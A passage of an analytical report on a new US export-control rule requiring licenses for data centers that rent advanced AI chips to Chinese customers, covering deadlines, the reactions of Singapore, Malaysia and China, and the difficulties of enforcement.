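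Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators may instead try to keep Chinese customers at unconnected sites, each just below the threshold. That would be legal if the sites really were separate, but it would make the chips less useful for training one large model. The firm also suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the counting method. The counting method could matter a great deal, for instance, to an operator with ten small Chinese customers if it has to add them together.

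"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, do not count toward the requirement. BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations and the Singapore company Sea Limited as examples of businesses that could benefit. Some of the Malaysian capacity that serves Chinese companies already runs shopping and social media, so that part may be able to continue without licenses. But a company that rents thousands of chips to recommend videos could use some of them to train a language model, and BIS would have to rely on the operator to notice and report it.

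### The deadline for existing services

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and can continue the service in the meantime. This grace period applies only to these existing services, although some early reports, including Garekar's, gave the impression that the whole rule would start after 90 days. A separate clause gives 30 days to some shipments that were already on their way.

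The operator must have the license, not just have applied for it, by the deadline, so the speed of BIS's decisions matters. In 1985, a West German company reported waiting three or four weeks on average for re-export decisions on goods that were mostly much simpler. An operator with several Chinese customers may need to establish who owns each one before it can apply.

BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to expand and will need more American chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants and can make money from them for several years.

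The rule also includes statements about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable", and they could worry operators who relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014. The rule depends on operators coming forward, but some may hesitate to apply for a license if applying would amount to admitting that they had already done something BIS considers unlawful.

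### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Within hours, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to advanced chips.

Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that on November 17 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. Wong expected some effect on transshipment but thought Singapore could manage it. The government was more concerned about chips used by data centers in the country. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips. The new license requirement depends on where the chips go, so payment by a Singapore office should not trigger it if the chips are delivered to Japan.

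The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access. A week later, Wong described a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement in Singapore. The license requirement seems to have sped up these talks, although Singapore had already allowed BIS to inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore had not won an exemption by early December.

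Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule, planned to notify the 117 data center projects it had approved, and began reviewing shipments. On December 1 it asked the US government for the names of companies that had imported the chips, because it did not have the records. The request confirmed the main weakness of Malaysia's 2025 permit, which covers chips leaving the country but not those coming in.

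There is a practical case for granting the request. Emirati officials asked Washington for similar help in 2007. But the United States may not have a complete list of past buyers in Malaysia either, since most of them did not need a license until November. It could ask Nvidia and the server makers for their sales records. License applications and the reports on American-owned companies should now give BIS much better information about new shipments, and BIS could share some of that information with Malaysia.

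Garekar warns that the rule could end the data center boom in Southeast Asia. Malaysia has the most to lose, because people in the industry think about half of its capacity serves the Chinese market. Lenders there had begun to hold back before the rule was announced. The exclusion for American companies may limit the damage, since they were already the largest foreign investors in Malaysia, but it does less for the local companies that the Malaysian government also wants to encourage.

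### China threatens countermeasures

China objected on behalf of its own companies and, to some extent, the countries where they do business. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction. The commerce ministry said the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not say what they would be.

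The warning came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi Jinping and Trump (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). It may have been partly a bargaining position. But it puts Malaysia and Singapore in a position similar to Sweden's in the 1980s, when Moscow accused it of "catering" to the United States. Both trade heavily with China, and Beijing will now find it easier to notice any help they give American inspectors.

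### Who wrote the rule and who has to enforce it

The most unusual criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

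Other departments have shaped export controls before, and the Defense Department did much to tighten them in the 1980s. A rule can be sound whoever drafts it, but BIS may have trouble applying this one. It has to decide what counts as a linked data center, tell a recommender system from other uses, and answer questions from companies that have 90 days to comply. Its officials would normally have worked through many of these issues while writing the text. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so BIS may not have time to correct mistakes before the February deadline.

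Enforcement will be harder than writing licenses. To find out who is using a data center's chips, an inspector needs customer contracts, ownership records and some evidence of what the computers are doing. BIS would have to get these from private companies in countries whose governments say they do not enforce unilateral American controls. Singapore has offered to help, but as the Megaspeed case showed, inspectors there can learn little about servers that have gone to Malaysia.

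The choice of countries matters less for rentals than for shipments. Smugglers can try to ship through a country that BIS left off the list, at least until the secretary of commerce adds it. The remote access requirement applies worldwide, so an operator cannot avoid it by moving from Johor to an unlisted country.

### Had softer measures failed?

The case for the rule is strongest on smuggling. Despite Singapore's export law, Malaysia's permit and Nvidia's own rules for customers, large numbers of servers seem to have been diverted. BIS should at least learn from license applications who is buying the chips before they leave.

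Still, some of these measures had little time to work. Malaysia's permit was only 16 months old when BIS issued the rule, and much of the suspected smuggling took place before the permit existed. The United States could also have required licenses for both countries in October 2023, when it extended the requirement to the Gulf.

Voluntary measures had little to enforce on remote access, however. Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business, but no American or Malaysian law prohibited the rentals. BIS had known about this gap since at least 2023, and only a change in American law, or in the laws of each host country, could have closed it. On this point, Washington needed the rule if it wanted its ban on sales to Chinese-owned data centers to have much effect.

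It is too early to judge the results. By December 5 the rule had been in force for 16 days, and operators with existing Chinese customers still had more than two months to get licenses. The first useful evidence will be how many operators apply and how BIS handles their applications. A low number would be hard to interpret, because operators might have dropped their Chinese customers, split them among separate sites, or decided nobody was likely to check.
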